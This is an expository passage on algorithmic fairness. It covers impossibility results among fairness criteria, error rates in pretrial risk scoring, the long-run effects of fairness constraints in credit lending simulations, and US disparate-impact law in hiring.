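The proof is short. If a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who have the outcome. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome, y the average score of people with it, and p the base rate. Then:

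(1 − p)x + py = p, which gives x = p/(1 − p) × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. With base rates of 50% and 40%, x would have to equal 1 − y in the first group and two thirds of 1 − y in the second. Both equations can hold only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation, so the conditions no longer conflict. A score that gives everyone the base rate would then meet all three conditions, but it wouldn't help a judge distinguish between defendants.

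The proof does not depend on how anyone arrives at the scores, so it applies to a judge's estimates as much as to software. Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score that nearly meets all three conditions must predict almost perfectly or apply to groups with nearly equal base rates.

In *The Possibility of Fairness* (2023), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues argue that the conflict between fairness criteria is milder in practice if developers accept small gaps between groups. *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem*, by davidhoze, puts these gaps at 2 to 10%. Suppose that, for the invented groups above, the classifier has a true positive rate of 57.5% and a false positive rate of 36% in the group with the higher base rate, and 62.5% and 31% in the other. Precision is then about 61% and 57%, so no gap exceeds 5 points. But the false positive and false negative rates are now both higher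 in the group with the higher base rate, so a tolerance can hide lower accuracy for one group.

### What equal rates would cost

Corbett-Davies and colleagues treated pretrial detention as a constrained optimisation problem like those in the earlier sections. Their objective is:

maximise E[Y d(X)] − c E[d(X)]

Here d(X) is 1 if the rule detains a person with characteristics X and 0 if it releases them. Y is 1 if the person would commit a violent crime when released, and c is the harm of one detention, measured in violent crimes prevented. Detaining someone whose risk is r has an expected net benefit of r − c, so without a fairness constraint, the best rule detains everyone whose risk is above c, whatever their race.

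They proved what the best rule looks like under three constraints:

- **Demographic parity** requires a separate risk threshold for each group. The rule must detain the same share of each group, so it does best by taking the riskiest people in each.
- **Equal false positive rates** also require a threshold for each group, generally at different levels from those for demographic parity.
- **Conditional parity** requires equal detention rates among people with similar criminal records. The threshold depends on both the group and the record.

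The argument for equal false positive rates starts from a rule that detains some lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk people from the same group. Releasing some of those lower-risk people and detaining the same number of the higher-risk people instead reduces the number of people detained unnecessarily. The rule can then detain more high-risk people before the false positive rate returns to its old level, so it prevents more crime at the same false positive rate.

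"Algorithmic Decision Making and the Cost of Fairness" estimates how much fairness constraints reduce public safety, using 3,377 defendants from ProPublica's data and counting only arrests for violent crimes. The researchers trained their own risk model without race as an input, and it predicted slightly better than COMPAS. Every rule had to detain 30% of defendants. They repeated the analysis on 100 random splits of the data, fitting the model and thresholds on 70% of the defendants and measuring the results on the rest.

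| Constraint | Detainees who are low risk | Estimated rise in violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Conditional parity | 10% | 4% |

"Low risk" means the unconstrained rule would have released the person. The last column compares violent crime by released defendants with the level under that rule. Because the number of detainees is fixed, each low-risk person in jail takes the place of a higher-risk person who goes free.

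The unconstrained rule also has a drawback, since it detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black and 14% of white defendants.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues leave the choice to policymakers, but they note that race-specific thresholds would probably face the strictest form of constitutional review in US courts. Their figures cover only immediate effects, not what detention does to families and neighbourhoods over time, and their model assumes that every detention does equal harm.

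That last assumption matters for a stronger claim in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018), that equal error rates can hurt both black and white people. The paper supposes that the right threshold is 25%, meaning that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. Equalising false positive rates with the least overall harm then requires thresholds of about 17% for white defendants and 31% for black defendants. (The 2018 text prints these two figures the other way round, but it also states that white defendants face the overly strict threshold.) The rule therefore jails some white defendants whose risk does not justify it. It also releases some higher-risk black defendants, and if most violent crime happens within communities, black neighbourhoods bear more of the resulting crime.

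This conclusion follows only if 25% is the right threshold for both groups. If detention does more damage to black defendants and their families, the right threshold for them is higher, and part of the move towards 31% is an improvement.

### Error rates depend on how risk is spread

Even if two groups had the same base rate, a single threshold could still produce different error rates. Suppose groups C and D each have 100 people and a base rate of 30%, and a court detains everyone whose risk is above 40%. In group C, 50 people have a 10% risk and 50 have a 50% risk. In group D, 80 people have a 25% risk and 20 have a 50% risk.

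| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Detained | 50 | 20 |
| Detained, would not reoffend | 25 | 10 |
| Released, would reoffend | 5 | 20 |
| False positive rate | 25/70 = 36% | 10/70 = 14% |
| True positive rate | 25/30 = 83% | 10/30 = 33% |
| Precision | 50% | 50% |

The court applies the same standard to everyone, and the risk estimates are correct. The false positive rates differ because more of group C's members are above the threshold. Whether a court applies the same standard to both groups depends on how it treats people at the threshold (the margin), but an error rate averages over everyone above it, however far above they are. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

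A higher false positive rate can therefore mean that a group faces a lower threshold, which would be discrimination, or that its risks are distributed differently. We cannot tell which from the rate alone. A higher rate also does not show that the model has worse information about the group. Corbett-Davies and Goel measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-reoffender. For violent crime in Broward County, this was 76% for black defendants and 75% for white defendants, even though black defendants had a much higher false positive rate.

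A developer can lower a group's false positive rate by making the predictions worse. Corbett-Davies and Goel gradually merged low-risk and high-risk black defendants and gave each merged group its average risk. This moved scores toward the overall average of about 21%, below the 25% threshold for detention, so fewer people exceeded it. By the time the false positive rates were equal, accuracy for black defendants had fallen to 57%, where 50% is chance, and those still detained were no longer the riskiest. A developer who only has to equalise false positive rates could therefore do so without helping anyone identify dangerous defendants, while jailing some harmless ones more or less at random.

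Police can also change the false positive rate without any change to the classifier. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine a crackdown on minor drug offences that brings many low-risk black defendants into the system. The court releases them before trial, and they do not reoffend. In ProPublica's figures, about 1,640 such arrests would lower the false positive rate for black defendants from 45% to 23%, the rate for white defendants. The same 805 people would still be wrongly labelled higher risk, and about 1,640 more people would have been arrested.

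### Whether unequal error rates are unfair

The case for equal error rates starts with the people who bear the errors. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that if non-reoffenders in one group have higher scores than those in another, they have done nothing to deserve it. Chouldechova shows how this turns into unequal punishment. Suppose a court gives low-risk defendants the minimum penalty and high-risk defendants the maximum. Among people who do not reoffend, the average penalties of the two groups then differ by:

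(maximum − minimum) × (FPR of one group − FPR of the other)

If defendants scored as high-risk receive sentences 12 months longer than those scored as low-risk, the Broward error rates imply that black defendants who don't reoffend receive an average of 2.6 months more than white defendants who don't. Chouldechova also simulated sentences based on Pennsylvania's guidelines. In nearly every category of offence, black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants with the same reoffending outcome.

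Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, accepts that such errors do harm but denies that a gap in false positive rates makes them unfair. He describes a teacher who grades two sections of a class. Section 1 has 20 papers that deserve an A and 10 that deserve a B, and Section 2 has the reverse. The teacher wrongly gives a B to 2 of the 20 A papers in Section 1 and 4 of the 10 in Section 2, so the false positive rates are 10% and 40%, although 80% of the Bs in each section are correct. A student in Section 2 who wrongly got a B complains that being in that section made him four times as likely to get the wrong grade. Long replies that the student can complain about the error, but not about unfairness to his section, because the teacher used one rubric and a B is equally reliable in both.

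Long's numbers hold only if the A papers in Section 2 are harder to tell from B papers. If the teacher were equally likely to misjudge any A paper, the false positive rates would be equal and the grades would not be calibrated. Whether the student has a grievance may depend on why those papers are harder to judge. In Broward County, black defendants had higher estimated risks partly because they were more likely to have prior arrests. If some of those arrests reflect heavier policing, a person who will not reoffend looks riskier for reasons outside their control. That complaint is about the evidence, which changing the threshold does not improve.

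In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden imagines a case without tainted evidence. People in two rooms each hold a coin with a known chance of landing heads, and a predictor uses only that chance to predict each flip. The predictor seems perfectly fair, yet its error rates can differ between rooms, just as they do between groups C and D. Hedden concludes that fairness cannot require equal error rates, and that of the statistical criteria he considers, it could require only calibration within groups. His argument refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair, but it doesn't show that they are harmless in court, where no one knows the true chances and the evidence may come from unequal treatment.

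In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends a more modest role for error rates. She argues that calibration and precision concern what a decision-maker should believe, while fairness also concerns what they do. Any rule for acting under uncertainty balances false positives against false negatives. A difference in that balance between groups suggests, but does not prove, that the rule gives their interests different weight. In Broward County there were about 1.5 false positives for every false negative among black defendants, and about 0.8 among white defendants.

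This evidence is inconclusive because the ratios can differ even when the court weighs two groups' interests identically. Groups C and D, for example, have ratios of 5 and 0.5. The ratio can still be a reason to investigate, particularly when an outsider cannot see the thresholds or the data behind the scores.

Long agrees that decisions should reflect how much harm errors do, and he argues that this is the proper reason for treating groups differently. If preventing a violent crime does four times as much good as a detention does harm, the risk threshold for detention should be 25%. If detention does 20% more harm to black defendants, their threshold should be 30%. This can justify a race-specific threshold, but the size of the adjustment depends on the harm, not on the gap in base rates.

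He also asks what would happen if a high score brought a cash payment instead of detention. Equal false positive rates would still require a higher threshold for black defendants, who would then lose money. Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023), in *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, found the same pattern in survey data on diabetes. They assume that screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. Among patients with diabetes, that threshold misses 1.7% of white patients and fewer than 0.1% of Asian patients. To make both rates 0.7%, doctors would have to screen white patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients only above 2.5%. An Asian patient with a 2% risk would then miss a worthwhile test.

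In a 2023 revision of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues extend this criticism to many other definitions of fairness. They argue that common fairness constraints typically produce "strongly Pareto dominated" policies, meaning roughly that another available policy would do better on every goal at stake.

### What calibration can miss

Calibration is not enough to make a score fair. Corbett-Davies and colleagues describe a malicious official who wants to release every white defendant. In both groups, 20% of people reoffend, and the official detains anyone with a score above 30%. The official uses prior arrests to assign black defendants risks of 10%, 20% or 40%, but ignores arrests for white defendants and gives them all a score of 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but the official detains only black defendants.

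According to the paper, there is no known evidence that any developer has done this on purpose, but accidentally leaving out useful information can have the same effect. An auditor who checked only calibration would miss the problem in this example, but comparing error rates would expose it, because the false positive and true positive rates for white defendants would both be zero.

A score can also be calibrated for one pair of groups and not for another. Corbett-Davies and Goel report that fewer than half of women with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of men with that score. Women with a 7 reoffended about as often as men with a 5. A judge who read the score the same way for everyone would detain some women while releasing men who posed a greater risk. Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women for this reason. Northpointe offered a test designed for women,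 but ProPublica found that Broward County did not use it.

Both sides also measure crime by arrests. Chouldechova notes that US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19% of property crimes in 2015, so some of the people counted as non-reoffenders probably did reoffend. This matters most if the police catch one group more often. Suppose they arrest 80% of black reoffenders and 70% of white reoffenders within two years. Then the nearly equal arrest rates of 61% and 60% at a score of 7 would correspond to true reoffending rates of about 76% for black defendants and 86% for white defendants. The score would seem calibrated while understating the risk of white defendants. The false positive rates would also be wrong, since they count undetected reoffenders as innocent.

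Corbett-Davies and colleagues reply that the problem is smaller for serious crime. They cite research by Skeem and Lowenkamp in which the racial make-up of people arrested for violent offences matched victims' reports. This supports their estimates of the constraints' effects, which use violent crime, more than it supports ProPublica's main table or the calibration figures for a score of 7, which also count arrests for minor offences.

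Some reforms would reduce the harm without deciding which error rate to equalise. Corbett-Davies and colleagues suggest collecting better data, raising the threshold so that courts detain fewer people of every race, or supervising risky defendants in the community instead of jailing them. Under Chouldechova's formula, halving the difference between the lightest and heaviest penalty would halve the racial gap in average penalties among people who do not reoffend, without changing any scores.

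## Bank lending on credit scores: equal approval rates and later harm

A loan that the borrower cannot repay harms them later, when the default lowers their credit score and makes the next loan harder to get. A constraint on approval rates counts this loan the same as one that the borrower repays. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018) worked out when the extra loans that a fairness constraint produces leave a disadvantaged group better or worse off after one round of lending.

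### The bank's break-even point and the borrower's

In the model, everyone has a credit score x, and a higher score means a higher chance ρ(x) of repaying. The disadvantaged group has lower scores on average. The bank sets a score threshold for each group to maximize its profit. If a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, the bank breaks even on borrowers with an 80% chance of repaying, because one default cancels the earnings from four repaid loans.

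The borrower has a different break-even point. In the simulation by Liu and colleagues, a repaid loan adds 75 points to the borrower's score and a default takes away 150, so the expected change is:

Δ(x) = 75ρ(x) − 150(1 − ρ(x))

This is zero when the chance of repaying is two thirds. The average change for a whole group is:

Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

Here π(x) is the share of the group with score x, and τ(x) is the chance that the bank approves someone with that score. People the bank refuses keep their old score.

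A loan to someone with a 75% chance of repaying therefore loses the bank money but raises the borrower's expected score. A fairness constraint can help borrowers by producing more loans of this kind. A loan to someone with a 50% chance loses the bank money and lowers the borrower's expected score. Liu and colleagues assume that the bank's break-even point is always stricter than the borrower's, since a bank can lose the whole sum it lends but earns only the interest. Under this assumption, a bank that maximises profit without a fairness constraint never lowers a group's average score.

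### The outcome curve

Suppose the bank approves a group's members in order, starting with the safest. The outcome curve shows how the group's average score changes as the approval rate rises. Here is an invented group A of 100 people in five classes of 20:

| Approval rate | Repayment chance of the last 20 approved | Their expected change in score | Change in the group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
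| 20% | 90% | +52.5 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 70% | +7.5 | +12.0 |
| 60% | 50% | −37.5 | +4.5 |
| 80% | 30% | −82.5 | −12.0 |
| 100% | 10% | −127.5 | −37.5 |

The curve starts at zero, where the bank lends to no one, and rises to a peak at 40%. It then falls ever more steeply, because each new borrower is a worse risk than the last. A profit-maximising bank stops at 20%, and Liu and colleagues compare all other rates with that point:

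- **Relative improvement:** between 20% and 44%, the group's average rises by more than it would without a constraint.
- **Relative harm:** below 20%, or between 44% and about 65%, the average still rises, but by less.
- **Active harm:** above about 65%, the average falls.

### When equal approval rates help

In a second group, B, 70 of every 100 people have a 90% chance of repaying and 30 have a 50% chance. Without a constraint, the bank approves 70% of group B and 20% of group A. Under demographic parity, the bank can choose any approval rate as long as it is the same for both groups. A high rate means making bad loans to group A, while a low rate means turning away good customers in group B. Which choice loses the bank less money depends on how large the groups are.

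| Group A's share of applicants | Most profitable common rate | Change in group A's average score |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | +10.5 |
| 30% | 40% | +12.0 |
| 20% | 60% | +4.5 |
| 10% | 70% | −3.75 |

When group A is the majority, the constraint leaves its approval rate unchanged at 20%, and the bank lowers group B's rate to match. When group A makes up 30% of the population, its average score rises by the largest possible amount. When it makes up only 10%, the bank would rather make a few bad loans to group A than refuse many good ones to group B, and group A's average score falls.

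Liu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. If approving group A at group B's old rate would lower group A's average score, demographic parity causes active harm whenever group A is a small enough share of the population, so small minorities are the most exposed to overlending.

Equal opportunity can also lead to overlending, but often less, because it compares only people who would repay. In the last row of the table, it would bring group A's approval rate to about 57% instead of 70%, and the average would rise by 5.7 points, compared with 10.5 points without a constraint. Liu and colleagues give conditions under which equal opportunity avoids the active harm that demographic parity causes, for example when the two groups' scores have the same spread around different averages. But they also found settings in which demographic parity helps and equal opportunity harms.

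Equal opportunity can even reduce lending to the disadvantaged group. Suppose 30 of the 100 people in group A, the disadvantaged group, have a 90% chance of repaying and the other 70 have a 10% chance. In group B, 50 people have a 90% chance and 50 have a 70% chance. Without the constraint, the bank approves 30% of group A and 50% of group B. But its loans reach 27 of group A's 34 expected repayers (79%) and only 45 of group B's 80 (56%), so by the standard of equal opportunity, the bank underserves group B.

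Unless group A makes up more than about three quarters of applicants, the bank loses the least profit by complying through refusing loans to about 9 of group A's 30 safe borrowers. No one in group B gains a loan, and the rise in group A's average score shrinks from 15.8 points to 11.2. Liu and colleagues attribute this result to high inequality within the disadvantaged group. Demographic parity cannot have this effect, because the group with the lower approval rate never gets fewer loans under it than under profit maximisation.

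### The simulation with real credit scores

Liu and colleagues applied the model to 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which run from 300 to 850. The data include each person's race and whether they fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the following 18 to 24 months. Liu and colleagues estimated the distribution of scores and the chance of repayment at each score for Black and white borrowers, and set the population at 18% Black and 82% white. They assumed the gains and losses in score after each loan rather than measuring them.

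| Policy | Default costs the bank 4 times the profit on a repaid loan | Default costs it 10 times the profit |
|---|---|---|
| Profit maximisation | No active harm | No active harm |
| Demographic parity | Black group's average score falls | No active harm |
| Equal opportunity | No active harm | No active harm |

At a ratio of 4, equal opportunity and profit maximisation had similar effects on the Black group's average score.

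Demographic parity caused harm when the bank was more lenient. At a ratio of 10, the bank needs a 91% chance of repayment to break even. Bad loans are then so costly, compared with the good loans it would have to forgo, that it chooses a lower common approval rate. The stricter bank also denies more people loans that would have raised their expected scores, so a constraint could help more people.

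"Active harm" here means a lower average score, which is a narrow measure. Among borrowers with a 60% chance of repaying, six in ten gain 75 points, but the average score is still expected to fall by 15. The score also leaves out what people did with the money. Someone who bought a car to get to work and later defaulted may or may not regret the loan. Liu and colleagues note that many of their results hold for any measure of well-being, but a different measure could move the borrower's break-even point and change which policies count as harmful.

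### If refusal has a cost

The model treats refusal as harmless. Liu and colleagues defend this for credit scores, since a refused application lowers a score only slightly compared with a default, but they also show how to include harm from refusal. In the invented group A, the bank refuses 80 people without a constraint and 30 under demographic parity at 70%. The group would therefore do better under parity, despite the defaults, if each refusal did even moderate harm (more than 28.5 points). A refusal might do that much harm if it pushed people towards much more expensive lenders.

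The conclusions also depend on whether the bank knows the true repayment chances. Suppose it underestimates everyone's chance in group A by 20 percentage points. The safest members then seem to have a 70% chance of repaying, so without a constraint the bank lends to no one in the group. Any approval rate up to about 65% is then an improvement, whereas with accurate estimates only rates between 20% and 44% were.

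The error also makes the bank more cautious under the constraint. When group A makes up 20% of applicants, the common approval rate under demographic parity falls from 60% to 40%, the rate at which group A gains most. Liu and colleagues prove that, in general, a bank that underestimates a group's scores lends it too little, with or without demographic parity, and that this widens the range in which constraints help. The result for equal opportunity needs a further condition on the errors. In the 2003 data, Black and white borrowers with the same score repaid at different rates, which Liu and colleagues say could mean that the scores mismeasure one group.

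### Aiming at the outcome itself

Someone who can predict how loans affect borrowers well enough to foresee this harm could use the same predictions to choose a better policy. Liu and colleagues propose this problem in place of a fairness constraint:

maximise Δμ for the disadvantaged group

subject to: the bank gives up less than δ of its maximum profit

The solution is to lend up to the peak of the group's outcome curve, or as close to it as the budget δ allows. In the invented example where group A makes up 30% of applicants, demographic parity and the outcome rule both approve 40% of group A. Under parity, the bank also has to refuse 30 of every 100 people in group B, most of whom would have repaid. If a repaid loan earns £1, parity costs the bank £13.50 per 100 applicants, and the outcome rule costs £3.

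The outcome rule leaves approval rates at 40% and 70%, so it would fail a demographic parity test. It also takes no account of group B, so it doesn't limit the gap between the groups. Unlike a constraint on approval rates, it needs a reliable forecast of how loans affect people. Liu and colleagues accept that the quality of this forecast determines how far regulators could rely on the rule.

### Borrowers' interests and lenders' incentives

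Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, show that a constraint can hurt a disadvantaged group even without delayed effects. They treat each fairness definition as an assumption about what loans are worth to people. Under demographic parity, every loan is worth the same to whoever gets it, while under equal opportunity, loans have value only for people who repay. A regulator who picks the wrong assumption may misjudge which group is worse off, and the constraint then takes loans from the group that needed help.

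This happened to group A's safe borrowers under equal opportunity. If every loan has the same value, group A was worse off at the start, with 30 loans per 100 people compared with 50 in group B. But the constraint treated group B as disadvantaged.

Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that a constraint helps the disadvantaged group whenever the regulator has correctly identified that group, judged by people's real interests. The regulator doesn't need to know exactly what a loan is worth to anyone. However, the paper's basic model assumes that a loan benefits applicants of every type on average. This rules out the overlending in the simulation by Liu and colleagues, where some borrowers would have been better off with a refusal.

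A constraint can also change how much a lender invests in accurate predictions. In *“Un”Fair Machine Learning Algorithms*, Fu, Aseri and colleagues compare equal opportunity with a rule that applies one threshold to everyone, regardless of group. In their model, the lender's software is worse at telling good from bad risks in the protected group, and the lender can pay to make it more accurate for everyone. Under equal opportunity, the lender must give up some safe borrowers or accept some risky ones, so it gains less from better predictions and invests less in accuracy. With a less accurate model, it becomes more cautious and raises its thresholds.

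This works against the lower threshold that equal opportunity would otherwise give the protected group. In markets where bad loans are expensive, the lender's caution can outweigh that benefit, and both groups get fewer loans than under the single threshold. The conclusion held when Fu and colleagues extended the model so that lending to a group improves later predictions about it. The argument is theoretical and depends on how strongly a real lender's spending on accuracy responds to the profit at stake. A lender that already has to compete on accuracy, or that buys its scores from outside, might barely change its spending.

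### Hiring quotas that make themselves unnecessary

Liu and colleagues follow people for one round because, they argue, designers usually review a system after some period and the wider economy may matter more after that. But a loan or a job can change what people do next, and these changes can build up over many rounds.

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, study a temporary constraint with lasting benefits. Their two groups have the same distribution of ability but different reputations. A group's reputation is the share of its members who do well in skilled jobs. Education costs more for the group with the worse reputation because its members have access to fewer resources. Fewer of them invest in it, so fewer become qualified, which keeps the reputation low. An employer who ignores group membership and hires the best-educated applicants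 does not break this cycle.

Hu and Chen impose demographic parity only on entry-level hiring. Later employers may hire whomever they like on the basis of past performance. The process has four steps:

1. Entry-level employers hire the same share of each group, taking the applicants who have invested most in education.
2. Since ability is equal across groups, the people they hire are equally able on average, though fewer of those from the disadvantaged group are qualified at first.
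3. The new workers' successes improve the group's reputation, which makes education cheaper for the next generation.
4. More of that generation become qualified, and the gap narrows again.

Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge to the same reputation and stay there. Employers have to adjust their hiring less and less to meet the constraint, until they would hire equal shares without it. If demand for skilled workers is high enough to keep wages at their maximum, the disadvantaged group ends up better off than under unconstrained hiring, and no group is worse off.

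Workers hired under the constraint in this model usually have the ability to succeed, unlike the extra borrowers in the lending model, who often default. Hu and Chen get this result by assuming that the groups have equal ability and that the cost of education falls as a group's reputation improves. If early hires failed often enough to damage the group's reputation, the recovery might not start.

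### The same constraint with opposite effects

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) includes both possibilities in one model. In each round, a bank or employer sees people's scores, but not whether they are qualified, and makes the most profitable decisions that the constraint allows. Each person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on whether they are qualified now and on the decision they received.

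Acceptance can give people a "leg-up", for example because a loan pays for training. It can also reduce their motivation, if people who have already been accepted stop trying. An invented example shows how much this matters:

| | Accepted | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified | 30% | 10% |
| Chance that a qualified person stays qualified | 90% | 80% |
| Long-run share qualified if everyone gets this decision | 75% | 33% |

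Here acceptance helps, so a constraint that raises a group's approval rate moves the group towards 75%. If the two columns were swapped, the same constraint would move it towards 33%.

Zhang and colleagues prove a version of this for groups that respond differently to decisions but whose equally qualified members have the same distribution of scores. Demographic parity and equal opportunity can narrow the long-run gap in qualifications, and do not widen it, when the leg-up effect dominates. When loss of motivation dominates, neither constraint narrows the gap and both can widen it. They also describe groups that would have become equally qualified without any constraint, but become unequally qualified under either one if their equally qualified members have different distributions of scores.

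They then simulated repeated lending with credit-score data for Black and white borrowers, choosing settings in which getting a loan helps people qualify for later ones. Demographic parity generally produced the more equal result in the long run. Equal opportunity sometimes increased inequality, in settings where qualified people who had been refused often lost their qualification. This reverses the ranking from the one-round simulation, where demographic parity caused harm. The two simulations make different assumptions about what happens to people who get a loan too early. In the one-round simulation, a default lowers their score, while in the repeated simulation, the loan itself makes them more likely to repay the next one.

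Zhang and colleagues also consider changing the responses directly, for instance by training borrowers. In their model, raising any of the four chances in the table raises the group's long-run share of qualified people. If two groups' chances differ too much, no choice of thresholds can make the groups equal without this kind of support.

### Long-run lending models of 2025 and 2026

More recent work also lets the pool of applicants change. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) describes a 2025 credit-market model in which demand for loans responds to lending policy and a fixed constraint can have unintended long-run effects on who gets what. *FairSense* (2025) gives an example of a lender that satisfies demographic parity at launch by approving more people from the lower-scoring group. If these borrowers default more often, their scores fall, and the system may become unfair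 even though the model hasn't changed. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) suggests, from a simulation on synthetic data, that lenders may need to reset their constraints periodically.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, use the model and credit data of Liu and colleagues to ask whether lending more to the disadvantaged group can pay off for the bank. As before, a borrower's credit score rises by 75 points after repayment and falls by 150 after a default, but a refused applicant now loses 50 points. The bank loses five times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, so it breaks even when the chance of repayment is 83%.

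A borrower at the bank's break-even point earns it nothing, on average, from today's loan. But a borrower who repays comes back as a better customer, and the bank can refuse future loans to one who defaults and so lose nothing more. Lending slightly below the break-even point can therefore increase the bank's later profit. It can also raise borrowers' expected scores, because their own break-even point is lower, at 67%.

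When the simulated bank aimed to raise the approval rate of the worse-off group, some policies that lowered the Black group's credit score threshold from about 655 to about 580 left the bank better off in the next round than policies that gave fairness little or no weight. The white group's threshold did not change. When the aim was to close the gap in approval rates, the bank also raised the threshold for white applicants, who made up 88% of the population in this version. The loss of good customers outweighed the gain, so ignoring fairness was the most profitable policy in the next round as well.

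Valdrighi and colleagues also found that giving fairness a small weight could improve a lender's accuracy in the next round while Black applicants became less likely to repay. They assumed that repaying a loan does not raise a credit score, that being refused does not lower it, and that a default still lowers it by 150 points. They judged the lender by its accuracy, so refusing someone who would have repaid counted as an error. The extra loans led to defaults, and the people who defaulted were then easy to classify as bad risks. A lender that tracked only its accuracy and the Black approval rate would not have seen that it was adding to the group's disadvantage.

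Palit, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Eutopia*, built a simulator that runs for thousands of rounds. It contains 12,000 men and 12,000 women with characteristics drawn from income data, and the men start out wealthier. Borrowers who repay gain wealth. People apply more often if their group is wealthier or has had more approvals in the past. Palit and colleagues trained a lender that takes these responses into account, and gave it different goals:

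| Goal | Profit (millions) | Final gap in average wealth | Men's wealth gain divided by women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 7.50 | 1,181 | 4.7 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal true positive rates | 7.44 | 1,087 | 4.0 |
| Profit, with a penalty for unequal wealth | 4.91 | 47 | 1.05 |

The lender soon equalised true positive rates. The penalty then had no further effect, and the lender behaved almost as if profit were its only goal. Creditworthy men and women who applied had nearly equal chances of approval, but men applied about four times as often and received about four times as many loans per person. The share of women receiving a loan in each training period peaked at 5 to 7% and then fell to 1.8%. Equal opportunity compares approval rates only among applicants, so it does not account for people who have stopped applying.

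A penalty on the wealth gap kept working as long as the gap lasted, and the lender still earned two thirds of the maximum profit. The penalty succeeded only when the lender anticipated how people would respond. A lender using an ordinary learning method with the same penalty earned far less and overcorrected, so that women's wealth grew about five times as fast as men's. The simulator also understates the harm of lending widely, because a default costs the lender money but takes nothing from the borrower. The overlending that lowered scores in the 2018 simulation would therefore not harm borrowers in this one.

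## Hiring with group membership hidden from the model

The lenders in the previous section could set a separate threshold for each group. A US employer that did this with a hiring test would break the law, even if it wanted to help a disadvantaged group. Yet an employer may also have to defend itself in court if it selects groups at very different rates. Some developers therefore use the protected attribute during training, to measure and limit the gap, but hide it from the finished classifier. The classifier then treats applicants with identical files alike, but the constraint helps and harms different people than separate thresholds would.

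### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats people differently because of a protected attribute, either openly or through a proxy chosen for that purpose. Disparate impact occurs when a seemingly neutral practice unjustifiably harms one group, whatever the employer intended.

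The Supreme Court first read disparate impact into Title VII in 1971, in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* The company required workers to have a high school education or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately held back black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company.

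Congress wrote this kind of liability into the statute in 1991. A claim that reaches trial now has three steps, which the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
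3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity.

The four-fifths rule is a rough check for the first step. Four federal agencies adopted it in 1978, in guidelines that the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel now considers unconstitutional. According to the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact, so an employer whose test falls below that threshold should expect to have to justify the test.

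If men have the higher selection rate, a developer can turn the rule into a fairness constraint by requiring that 0.8 × rate(men) − rate(women) be at most zero. The constraint is linear in the two rates, so the reductions method can enforce it.

### Test scores adjusted by race

Before 1991, many public employment agencies adjusted test scores to deal with unequal results. They used the General Aptitude Test Battery, which measured cognitive, perceptual and motor skills. About 30 state agencies gave it to some 600,000 applicants a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Officials to Spend $6 Million on Study of Controversial Job Test*.

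The agencies converted each raw score into a percentile within the applicant's group: black, Hispanic or everyone else. They then referred applicants to employers in order of percentile. For one family of jobs, a black applicant with a raw score of 283 and a white applicant with 327 both had a reported score of 70. Employers saw only the reported score, not the applicant's group. The effect was much like demographic parity with a separate threshold for each group.

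A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the practice. Its *Recommendations for Referral and Score Reporting* compares two ideas of fairness from the testing literature, which are close to calibration and equalised odds. One of its examples is a study in which working carpenters took the test and their supervisors rated them as good or poor at the job.

| | White carpenters | Black carpenters |
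|---|---|---|
| Good workers who passed the test | 60 of 71 (85%) | 8 of 16 (50%) |
| People who passed but worked poorly | 9 of 69 (13%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

The first row suggests that the test is unfair to black carpenters, because it would reject half of the good ones. The second row suggests that the test already overrates them, because those who passed did worse at work. The same conflict arose in Broward County. The percentages here are imprecise because there were only 16 good black carpenters, and supervisors' ratings can be biased too.

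The committee gave more weight to the first row. The test predicted job performance only modestly, with an average correlation of about 0.30, so many capable people scored low and were rejected. This affected people of every race, but groups with lower average scores had more low scorers. The committee thought that groups already burdened by discrimination should not be hurt most by the test's weaknesses, and it recommended that agencies keep adjusting scores in some form.

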